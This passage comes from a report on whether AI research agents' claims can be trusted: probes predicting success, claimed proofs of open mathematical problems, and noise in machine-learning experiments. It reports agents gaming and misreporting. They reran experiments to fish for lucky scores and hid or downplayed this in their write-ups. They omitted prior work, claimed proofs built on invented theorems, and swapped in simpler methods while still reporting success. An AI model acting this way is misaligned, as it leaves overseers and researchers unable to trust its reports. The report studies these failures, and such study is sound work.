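To measure this ambiguity, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues stopped 500 solutions per model at six points each and had the model continue eight times from each point. The progress implied by a continuation differed from the average for its starting point by 2.7 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and by about 6 points for the two smaller models. The best progress bar had a much larger error of 16 points, so ambiguity probably explains only a small part of it. The comparison is rough because the continuations came from the original models and covered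 only one of the three mathematics benchmarks.

Labels based on eventual success are ambiguous too. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) had two small models continue partial solutions to mathematics problems. For 148 partial solutions, one to three of the first four continuations succeeded. After four more continuations, 55 of these partial solutions had three to five successes out of eight. A probe trained on a single outcome for each partial solution would learn to treat these cases as definite successes or failures, although both outcomes were about equally likely.

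The labels also depend on how many tokens each continuation may use. On an early set of problems, one of Bulut's models seemed to have sudden breakthroughs partway through its solutions, after which its continuations began to succeed. When he raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from just the first 16 tokens of its solutions. The apparent breakthroughs were the points where the remaining work became short enough to fit within the original limit.

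### Predicting success from the first four tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B's solutions would be correct. The model attempted 1,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, half easy and half hard. At ten points between the 4th and the 512th token, David averaged the final-layer hidden states of the last four tokens, compressed the result to at most 128 numbers and trained a probe on it. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The best baseline built from the output's length so far and the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.59.

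After four tokens, the model has barely started its answer, so the hidden state mostly reflects the question. Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only the half each problem came from would score about 0.77. David therefore tested the halves separately as well, and the probe scored 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. This removes the largest difference in difficulty, but problems within each half still differ. With only one solution per problem, the data can't show whether the probe had learned anything about the attempt itself.

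Bulut tested this with a public dataset in which another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. When attempts at different problems were mixed together, a probe much like David's scored 0.85 after four tokens, while predicting from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem scored 0.98. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, the probe's average score within each problem was 0.50, which is chance, and it stayed at chance up to the 512th token.

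This is strong evidence that the early signal came from problem difficulty. It isn't an exact replication, because Bulut's mixed score fell close to chance within 16 tokens, while David's stayed around 0.8 for about 100 tokens. Bulut also trained a probe to ignore differences between problems, and it detected a little information about individual attempts (AUROC 0.56 at token 32). Much of this came from three problems on which failures were rare. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without much reasoning.

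### Probes on coding agents

With coding agents, labels can come closer to measuring real progress, because researchers can test the program after every edit. Silva and colleagues did this for 22,714 runs by two open models, with a median of 52 steps per run. Probes on the models' hidden states predicted whether fewer tests failed than at the start (AUROC up to 0.84) and whether the program passed all its tests (up to 0.83). With shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to 0.50, which is chance level.

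The probes could also partly predict the state of the program many steps later. For one model, AUROC for predicting full correctness 25 steps ahead was about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on another. Silva and colleagues take this as a sign that agents anticipate their later edits. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion about written reasoning, that hidden states mostly support the next few local steps.

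Shuffling the labels does not rule out a simpler explanation for part of the coding result. Every run begins with a program that fails some tests, so a probe could beat chance just by detecting whether the agent had started editing or whether the task was easy.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) used some of the same runs, which included ten attempts at each task, and tested whether a probe could predict after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns which attempts would fail. Within a task, AUROC averaged 0.51 for both models, where 0.5 is chance. For the model analyzed most closely, the data ruled out scores above about 0.55. The hidden states did contain precise information about the length of the run so far and which code repository the agent was working on. Across tasks, three simple measures of length predicted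 failure better than the best probe.

Their example with two tasks shows that a predictor can easily seem to foresee failure when it only reflects how hard each task is. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate scores 0.90 over the 20 runs without using any information from individual runs. It scores exactly 0.50 within either task, because every attempt at that task gets the same prediction.

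Some information about the individual attempt appears later. On complete runs, a classifier using visible behavior, such as error messages and repetition, scored 0.66 within a task. In a separate set of runs by 17 models, similar classifiers worked less well on more capable agents, scoring 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The researchers estimate that stopping unpromising runs early would save enough computation to be worthwhile only at scores of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

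### Do activations know more than the agent reports?

Even a moderately accurate probe can be more useful than an agent's stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work on small models in which probes scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. Hathidara found a similar gap in agents before training them. In all three test environments, uncertainty computed from the model's output probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence did.

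Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested probes on coding agents that took up to ten turns. A probe using hidden states from the agents' actions scored between 0.65 and 0.84, while a measure based on the probabilities of the generated tokens scored between 0.45 and 0.70 on the same runs. The researchers didn't ask the agents for their confidence. They recorded only one run per task for each model, so task difficulty may again explain much of the result.

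*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with stated confidence, using short arithmetic problems. The researchers replaced one of a model's earlier answers with a wrong one and let the model continue. In five setups with small models, a probe distinguished altered from unaltered records with an AUROC above 0.98, but the models' text almost never expressed doubt. When asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave one of two extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

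Yet the same probe scored only 0.47 to 0.53 at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. It had learned to detect an error in the record, but a probe trained on final outcomes might have done better. Detecting earlier mistakes could still be useful during research, but it would not show whether the agent would recover from them.

Part of a probe's advantage may come from calibration, which is easy to correct when outcomes are known. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a probe had the best Brier score of six confidence signals, but after a standard statistical correction it was only slightly ahead, at 0.184 against 0.187 for the best signal based on the model's output.

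### Why a good score may not carry over to open problems

The success labels in these experiments came from known answers or test suites. On an open problem, every attempt so far may have failed, which leaves no successful examples to train a probe on. The probe then has to be trained on solved problems, and it is unclear which parts of what it learns there would still be useful.

If it mainly learned difficulty, it will give every attempt at a hard open problem a similarly low score. That could help someone decide which problem to try, but not which of ten attempts to continue. If it learned remaining length, its estimate will rise as the agent prepares to stop, even when the agent is about to write up a failed approach. The drop in accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens is also a concern because research agents can work for many hours.

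Test results can provide labels for training a probe even when no solution is known. Some open problems have a similar measure, such as the size of the best construction found so far, and a probe could learn to predict improvements in it. But the measure can keep improving under an approach that will never solve the problem, and many research questions have no such measure.

Training a probe requires the model's activations, so these experiments used open models, most of them small. Only the developers of the leading closed models, and anyone they give access to, can run the same tests on those models.

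## Claimed solutions to open mathematical problems

When an agent stops work on an unsolved mathematical problem, it has to report whether it found a solution. Tests can settle a claim about code in minutes, but an expert has to read a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, which sometimes takes days. Working out how often such claims are right requires knowing how many problems a system attempted, how many solutions it claimed, and how many of those held up when experts read them. Announcements of AI results often leave out the number of problems attempted.

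### An early admission of failure

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Former medalists graded its proofs, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The model gave "no answer" on the hardest problem, so all five solutions it claimed were right.

The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* adds an anecdote from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. For about a year, a Stanford mathematician had emailed Brown after each new reasoning model to ask whether it could solve the same unsolved problem, and the output was wrong each time. The Olympiad model could not solve the problem either, but it recognized that it couldn't. This was a welcome change, but the evidence covers only seven problems, and the account comes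 from the model's developer.

### First Proof, round one

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions from their own research. They already had the answers but kept them encrypted while anyone who wished tried the questions on an AI system. The questions were therefore not open problems, although their answers were unpublished.

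OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted ten attempts. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) names five that the company, after hearing from experts, thought had a high chance of being correct. The company also believed the attempt at problem 2 at first, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. If these six count as claims, five of them held up.

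Those claims relied partly on human judgment. OpenAI's staff suggested strategies to retry, passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. Both the people and the models missed the mistake about problem 2.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. A majority of assessors accepted its solutions to six of the ten problems, although Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that experts disagreed about one of them. Google DeepMind says the agent returned no solution to the other four. Public models solved two problems in the organizers' own tests, and outside groups that built scaffolds around them solved one more. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the magazine that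 all the systems together had solved perhaps eight problems and had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The public models' success rate in this round can't be calculated without a count of the claims in those pages.

### First Proof, round two

The organizers designed the second round, in May and June 2026, as a formal benchmark. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems, with no human help during the runs. Thirty experts refereed the answers without knowing which system had written each one. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Revisions counted as minor if the referee trusted a specialist to fix the error without further review.

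In the table, the column "Admitted" counts the failed answers that, according to the published summaries, acknowledged being incomplete.

| System | Answers | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Admitted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus), mainly GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA), GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | $117 |
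| Momus (Princeton), Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 3 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine answers because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it on problem 6. In all, 17 of the 39 answers passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. The table follows the editors' final decisions, but Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ranges, such as six or seven problems for the best system, because some answers were close to the threshold.

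Excluding the five answers presented as incomplete, half of the remaining answers passed (17 of 34). This is an estimate, because the summaries may not identify every answer presented as incomplete, and one answer that passed settled only some cases of its problem.

Half is probably more than one should expect on open problems. Every First Proof problem had a proof of at most eight pages, which its author had already found. An open problem may have no short proof, or its statement may be false. On the other hand, the organizers had tried the problems on several public models beforehand, and none had solved any of the final ten.

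### When systems admitted failure

According to the summaries, ChatGPT on its own admitted none of its five failures. The prompt, supplied by OpenAI, instructed it not to return until it had a complete proof, which left it no acceptable way to report that it had none. ProofCouncil and Moonshot, both built on the same model, each admitted one failure. Momus's three admissions are harder to interpret because a fault made its control software insert disclaimers into some outputs.

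Problem 4 asked for a proof of an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT deduced the result in a few steps from a theorem it had invented and attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. The invented theorem was essentially the statement to be proved. ProofCouncil, which uses the same base model, made some progress beyond the existing literature and said it had not proved the main result. Each system made only one attempt, and ProofCouncil also consulted other models, so the comparison doesn't show why their answers differed, only that the base model doesn't always claim a proof when it is stuck.

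ProofCouncil and Moonshot also tended to spend more on the problems they failed. ProofCouncil, which consults a council of other models when it gets stuck, spent $321, $673 and $951 on its three failures, but less than $90 each on four of the six problems it solved. Using low cost to predict its successes would correctly rank 16 of the 18 pairs of one solved and one failed problem, an AUROC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The same calculation gives 0.84 for Moonshot and 0.52 for ChatGPT alone, which spent between $8 and $16 on every problem. Momus solved only one problem, which was one of its more expensive ones. These samples are tiny, and cost probably reflects how hard a problem is rather than how good a particular proof is. Still, two of ProofCouncil's three failures came without a reported admission, and in those cases the high cost was a warning sign missing from the write-ups.

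### Typical errors

Referees repeatedly complained that the answers worked through routine steps in great detail and then rushed the hardest one. The answers often replaced the missing proof with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the claimed result.

Some answers overstated a real theorem. Problem 5 was whether a heat equation with random noise can have more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT claimed a complete, unconditional proof that it can't. The proof cited a published result as holding everywhere, but the result holds only *almost* everywhere, with possible exceptions in a set of measure zero. Closing that gap was the main difficulty, and ChatGPT itself had called the stronger property the key point. The editors said a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. ProofCouncil solved the problem with a new argument that impressed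 the referees.

On problem 3, about weighted sums of random coin tosses, ChatGPT and Moonshot both relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the works they cited. The referees found a counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas. They also noted that a slightly weaker version of the corresponding ChatGPT lemma is a form of an open conjecture. That conjecture is probably at least as hard as another that mathematicians have tried to prove for almost 40 years. ChatGPT had reduced the problem to a harder one and presented the reduction as a proof. The two systems were built on the same model and made much the same mistake, so their agreement was not evidence that the step was right.

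An unsupported step can also be true. For problem 8, ProofCouncil cited two sources for a crucial claim, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the claim is probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

Other answers presented a partial result as a complete solution. Momus's answer to problem 9 began by stating that the solution was only partial, but much of the rest was written as if it were complete. On problem 4, Moonshot proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Mathematicians can make the same mistake when they announce AI results. Liu asks colleagues not to claim major progress on a famous conjecture after solving an uninteresting variant of it.

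Mistakes like these are hard to catch from the quality of the writing. A person who doesn't understand a subject usually writes about it badly, but a model can write fluently about a theorem that doesn't exist. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, was struck by errors in the first round that no human who knew the vocabulary would make.

Some of the failed answers may have been close to a solution. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team told Castelvecchi (*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, 2026) that in some cases the systems lacked one critical, unexpected idea that the human proof uses to close the last gap. Such a proof can look nearly finished, although most of the difficulty may lie in the missing idea.

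### The 700 Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran the AI agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that checks each proposed solution in ordinary language, and mathematicians graded only the answers that passed.

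| Stage | Number | Share of clearly graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | |
| Clearly graded by people | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct and answered the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
| Apparently new as well | 4 | 2% |

The graders found the other 12 answers ambiguous, for example because the question itself was open-ended.

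About a third of Aletheia's graded answers were valid proofs of some statement. One in 15 answered the question Erdős intended, and one in 50 apparently contained a result new to mathematicians.

Of the 63 answers, 50 were technically correct but mathematically empty, leaving 13. Some problem statements were missing a condition, either because someone had copied them incorrectly or because Erdős himself had left it out. More often, a term had several valid meanings and Aletheia chose the wrong one because nobody had given it the website's conventions. In such cases, Aletheia may have assessed its proof correctly but wrongly concluded that it had solved the intended problem.

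Of the 13 solutions that answered the intended question, nine were for problems already solved in the literature. Aletheia identified five of those existing solutions and rediscovered the other four. Two of the four new results resolved a whole problem, and the other two each answered one part of a multi-part problem. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises.

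The count of new solutions was once as high as nine. It fell as the team and outside experts searched the literature, and again after publication, so accounts based on earlier versions can give higher numbers. In a similar earlier case, in October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" Erdős problems that were already solved. Another problem, which several AI systems solved, turned out to be a variant of an exercise from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

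These figures also imply that the verifier let through at least 22% of the wrong answers. If all 488 of the answers it did not pass were wrong, it let through at least 137 of about 625. If some of the 488 were right, or if Aletheia gave no answer to some problems, the rate was higher. Nobody graded the rejected answers, so the number of good proofs among them is unknown.

Human grading was not perfectly reliable either. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051, the most interesting of the four new results. Four accepted it, but the fifth did not, because an important deduction rested on "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, and Feng and colleagues published a solution from a different run instead.

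### Why rare success makes claims unreliable

When few proofs are correct, most of the proofs a checker accepts can be wrong even if it classifies most proofs correctly. Suppose a system writes a proof for each of 1,000 open problems, and 20 of the proofs are correct. If its checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of incorrect ones, it will accept 18 correct proofs and 49 incorrect ones. Only about 27% of the accepted proofs are correct.

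In general, if b is the base rate of right proofs, r the share of right proofs that the checker passes, and w the share of wrong ones that it passes, then

P(right | accepted) = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·w)

The table keeps r at 90% and varies the other two numbers.

| Share of proofs that are right | Right among accepted, if 5% of wrong proofs pass | Right among accepted, if 0.5% of wrong proofs pass |
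|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 2% | 27% | 79% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 27% |

People who have come to trust a checker on problems the system usually solves can therefore trust it too much on harder ones. The checker's error rates are the same in the top and third rows, but the share of accepted proofs that are right falls from 95% to 27%.

Repeated attempts add false solutions if the system reports the first proof that its checker accepts. Suppose it makes ten attempts at each problem, and the checker's mistakes are independent. The chance that the checker accepts at least one wrong proof for an unsolved problem is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. That produces about 393 false solutions among the 980 problems. Even if the checker also accepted all 20 real solutions, only about 5% of the reported solutions would be right. In practice mistakes repeat, as with the lemmas for problem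 3, so extra attempts would produce fewer false solutions than this. But the checker will probably accept the same wrong lemma again, which makes a second check by the same checker less useful.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family counts as one claimed result, the model claimed a result on about 9% of the problems.

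*OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Reading the results takes far longer than producing them. OpenAI released about half of them without verification and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

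OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. By Liu's account, the company revised another 14 within days. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that isn't an error rate because it also depends on how many manuscripts anyone had read closely by then. The shared error also shows that the 722 manuscripts are not independent claims.

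A later check found many more problems. Liu reports that OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. The group that built OSVerify selected this result for a list of its successes, so the 11 preprints may not be typical. A mistake also doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, and some of these may be easy to repair. The check gives good reason to doubt that the unverified manuscripts are error-free, but it can't show how many of the main theorems are false.

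By the base-rate formula, a small difference in the filter used before release could decide whether the unverified half of the results is mostly right or mostly wrong. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose the model wrote a proof for each of the 4,000 problems, and a checker that passes 90% of right proofs selected the 372 results. If the checker also passed 5% of wrong proofs, only about 182 of the 372 would be right. If it passed 1%, about 336 would be. If the verified half of the results are all correct, almost none of the unverified half would be right in the first case, and about four in five would be in the second.

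It would also help to know how the other 3,600 or so attempts ended, because the same 372 families could have resulted whether or not the model judged its own work well. It did if it mostly reported that those attempts had failed, but if it mostly claimed proofs that a later check rejected, then the successes were identified by the check rather than by the model.

### Computer-checked proofs from the same systems

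The models can nonetheless be strong at mathematics. In July 2026 L. Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about polynomial maps, in three or more dimensions. Others confirmed it within a day using Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten open problems, with a Lean certificate for each. In November Alpöge announced a proof, found while working with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof as a Lean formalization, reportedly about 17 million lines long.

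The base-rate example shows how such results can coexist with unreliable claims. If the 1,000 proofs go through a checker that never accepts a wrong one, only correct proofs remain, but the system still fails on 980 problems and is no better at recognizing its failures. The 20 problems it solves could include famous ones. A list of computer-checked breakthroughs is therefore strong evidence of what a system can solve, but very weak evidence that the next proof it announces without such a check is correct.

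Lists of successes also leave out failed attempts. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarked on his blog that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. The October release gave a total of about 4,000 problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) goes further by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures posed by mathematicians, so that nobody chooses the problems after seeing which ones a model can solve.

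Even a computer-checked proof may not capture the intended problem or contribute anything new, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research*. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can become infinite in finite time, along with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. This version includes an outside force, so the result did not settle the Millennium Prize problem, and mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement faithfully expressed the informal one. A computer could likewise have checked every step of the 50 empty answers to Erdős problems without detecting that they answered the wrong question.

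## Telling a real experimental improvement from noise

Unlike a correct proof, a machine learning result may not hold when someone checks it by running the experiment again, because training depends partly on chance. Training usually starts from random numbers inside the model and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and the same program often scores differently with another seed.

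Differences between repeated runs can be large. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), five repetitions of the same training update produced models that made a required click in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of test cases. A conclusion in an earlier draft was based on a single run that scored 0 out of 14.

Even a gain that survives repetition may come from a weak baseline (the existing method used for comparison) rather than from the new idea. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by cutting an unnecessarily long training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Those gains counted in the contest, but they aren't evidence for any new idea that an agent adds at the same time. The idea may also be old, as with the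 Erdős problems, and rerunning the experiment wouldn't reveal that.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran into all of these difficulties in an evaluation called InnovationEval (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The task was to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. The target was a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong baseline to beat, but no internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, program them, analyze the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

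Epoch AI measured success as a share of the human gain:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, so it would get more computing time than a faster method trained for the same number of steps. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method within the scope of the task. That left 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

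Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but dropped it after several negative experiments. In a separate test, the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original SDPO result, so part of the difficulty was in carrying out an idea rather than coming up with it.

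A negative result can be misleading, as when Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that works, probably because it had implemented the method incorrectly. Noise can also hide a real gain. Suppose a method scores one point higher than the baseline on average, and the scores of each vary with a standard deviation of one point. If an agent runs each once, the better method will score lower about 24% of the time.

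InnovationEval covers a single human discovery, so the percentages may not carry over to other research problems. The agents' behavior when they got stuck may be more general. Both reran nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score.

### The best of ten useless runs

Suppose a new method has no effect, and its scores are normally distributed around the baseline's average with a standard deviation of one point. A single run has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 points above that average, so the chance that ten independent runs all do is 0.933¹⁰, or 50%. The best of ten runs therefore beats the baseline's average by more than 1.5 points half the time, and by 1.54 points on average.

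The table extends the calculation to other numbers of runs. The true gain is zero in every row.

| Number of runs | Expected gain of the best run | Chance that at least one run looks 2 points better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.85 points | 7% |
| 10 | 1.54 points | 21% |
| 30 | 2.04 points | 50% |
| 100 | 2.51 points | 90% |

Tripling the noise from one point to three would triple all the expected gains. On an invented scale where the baseline scores 50 and SDPO scores 60, a 15% share of the human gain is 1.5 points. With one point of noise, the best of ten reruns would show about the same gain without any real improvement, so Epoch AI had to exclude gains from reruns before such a small share could count as evidence of progress.

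Economists call this effect the winner's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the name to AI systems that repeatedly change themselves and keep the changes that score best. It may happen to an agent that honestly believes it has run a fair search. An agent that tries ten different useless ideas once each and reports the best result gets the same 1.54 points on average as one that reruns a single useless idea ten times and reports the best run.

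An agent may also adopt the lucky score as the new record to beat, which sets the record 1.5 points above the method's true average. A later idea that is truly one point better than the baseline would then have only a 31% chance of beating the record in a single run, so the agent may discard it and keep the false improvement.

Trying many ideas and keeping the best is still a sensible way to search. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a GPT-5 agent attempted five research tasks three times each. Only one of the 15 runs beat the supplied baselines, but that run also beat the human reference solution. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) judges agents mainly by their best run, because one good insight is enough to help a scientific field. Over four runs with Claude Opus 4.6, gains from ordinary engineering were mostly repeatable. On one problem, the gain depended on a non-obvious change to the training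 objective, which the agent found in two of the four runs. A rare success may therefore be real, but it is a mistake to use the score that selected a method as the estimate of how good it is.

A fresh run of the selected method doesn't have this bias. If the method is useless, its expected gain on new seeds is zero, however lucky the first run was. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) reruns its best result with new seeds, reports the average of those runs instead of the original score, and credits an improvement only if it is large enough compared with the variation between seeds.

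Small gains take many runs to confirm. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, it takes 32 runs of each method before a half-point improvement is twice the standard error of the difference. At 100 GPU-hours per run, those 64 runs would need 6,400 GPU-hours, more than twice what each agent had in InnovationEval. Repeating runs is practical on tasks that need little compute. The image-classifier contest scored each solution by running it 200 times, which makes the error of the average about 14 times smaller than the error of a single run.

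### Agents that believe their false wins

In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) used records of earlier agent runs to measure how often agents mistake noise for progress in ordinary experiments, which InnovationEval doesn't show. They used a language model to extract what each agent had concluded from an experiment, then compared those conclusions with the logged results. One set of 310 experiments came from a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and another 150 came from tasks in which agents improved the design of computer hardware.

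An improvement counted as real if the experiment beat the best earlier result in that run. The table also gives the share of experiments that the agent later modified or extended.

| The agent's conclusion | Really improved: model training | Really improved: hardware | Built on later: model training | Built on later: hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
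| None stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

In the training contest, experiments that agents called improvements were much more likely to be real improvements than those they called failures, but five out of six claimed improvements were false. Shi and colleagues explain that rerunning the same configuration changed the result more than most deliberate changes did. In the hardware tasks, experiments that agents called improvements were no more likely to be real improvements than those on which they gave no opinion. Noise may matter less there, because a hidden grader scored the designs and the agents' own measurements may have differed from its scores.

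The false wins in the training contest look like honest mistakes, because 194 of the agents' 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that was not real. A lucky run was of little use to these agents, since Prime Intellect, the company that runs the contest, requires an average result that passes a test of statistical significance. An agent that knew a win was luck would therefore have had good reason to try something else. There is no similar evidence for the hardware agents, which built on their supposed failures slightly more often than on their supposed successes.

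### When the agent knew about the reruns

In the InnovationEval transcripts, by contrast, both agents recognized that rerunning nearly identical experiments would falsely inflate their scores, and both did it anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

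These were failures of reporting, whatever caused them. Readers can estimate how much of a gain came from luck if they know how many times an agent repeated an experiment and how much the scores vary. Without the number of reruns, a gain that came from luck looks like evidence for the method.

Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. They don't settle how much of the behavior was intentional cheating, real confusion or incoherence. Judging by the transcripts, ignorance of what reruns do is an unlikely explanation, but an agent can understand their effect during an experiment and still fail to account for it when writing the paper hours later. Forgetting would explain Sol's complete omission better than Fable 5's partial disclosure.

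The agents also oversold their methods. Both write-ups described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work the agents had drawn on in their reasoning. According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups were not directly untrue. The write-ups were misleading because of what they left out, so checking each sentence for false statements would have missed the problem.

The newer models did something similar. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main novelty, though the change contributed little to the score. That could be an honest mistake if the agent never tested its system without the change. Astra did not mention SDPO in its write-up or say that it had started from existing work. That omission is harder to explain as a mistake, because Astra had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO".

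Shi and colleagues occasionally found the same kind of selection on another set of training tasks. In 24 runs by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, they counted four instances of reward hacking. In three of these, the agent repeated one recipe with different seeds and kept the best score. Other models more often wrote training data based on the test questions. Misreporting is not universal in AI research runs, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* does not list it among the five recurring failures it identifies.

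### Four attempts to write a research paper

Noise is a problem only once an experiment tests the intended idea. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, followed four machine-learning projects from idea to paper and found that agents often failed to get that far but still reported success. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled planning and evaluation, while Claude Code, using two Claude models from 2025, ran the experiments and wrote the text.

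| Research idea | Outcome | Some of what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between agents that have not trained together | Failed while running the experiments | The system misread the future-work section of the paper it started from |
| Planning with a learned model of an unpredictable environment | Failed at evaluation | The agent replaced the planning method with a simpler one and used only one seed |
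| A different training objective for a learned model of an environment | Failed at evaluation | The plan assumed a fixed dataset, but the method has to learn while it acts |
| Detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training by measuring how much its answers vary | Published | Nobody noticed degenerate output until a person intervened |

In the second project, training hit time limits after completing only 1% of its steps. The agent rewrote the program around a simpler, familiar method and described the change as more efficient and in line with cutting-edge research. A good score would then not have been evidence about the original idea, and running more seeds would only have measured the simpler method more precisely.

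Trehan and Chopra also describe a case in which the baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks, and the agents had this result but went on to test their hypothesis anyway. If a working baseline scores 100 points and the agents' version scores 5, a new method that scores 10 is useless even though it doubles their baseline score.

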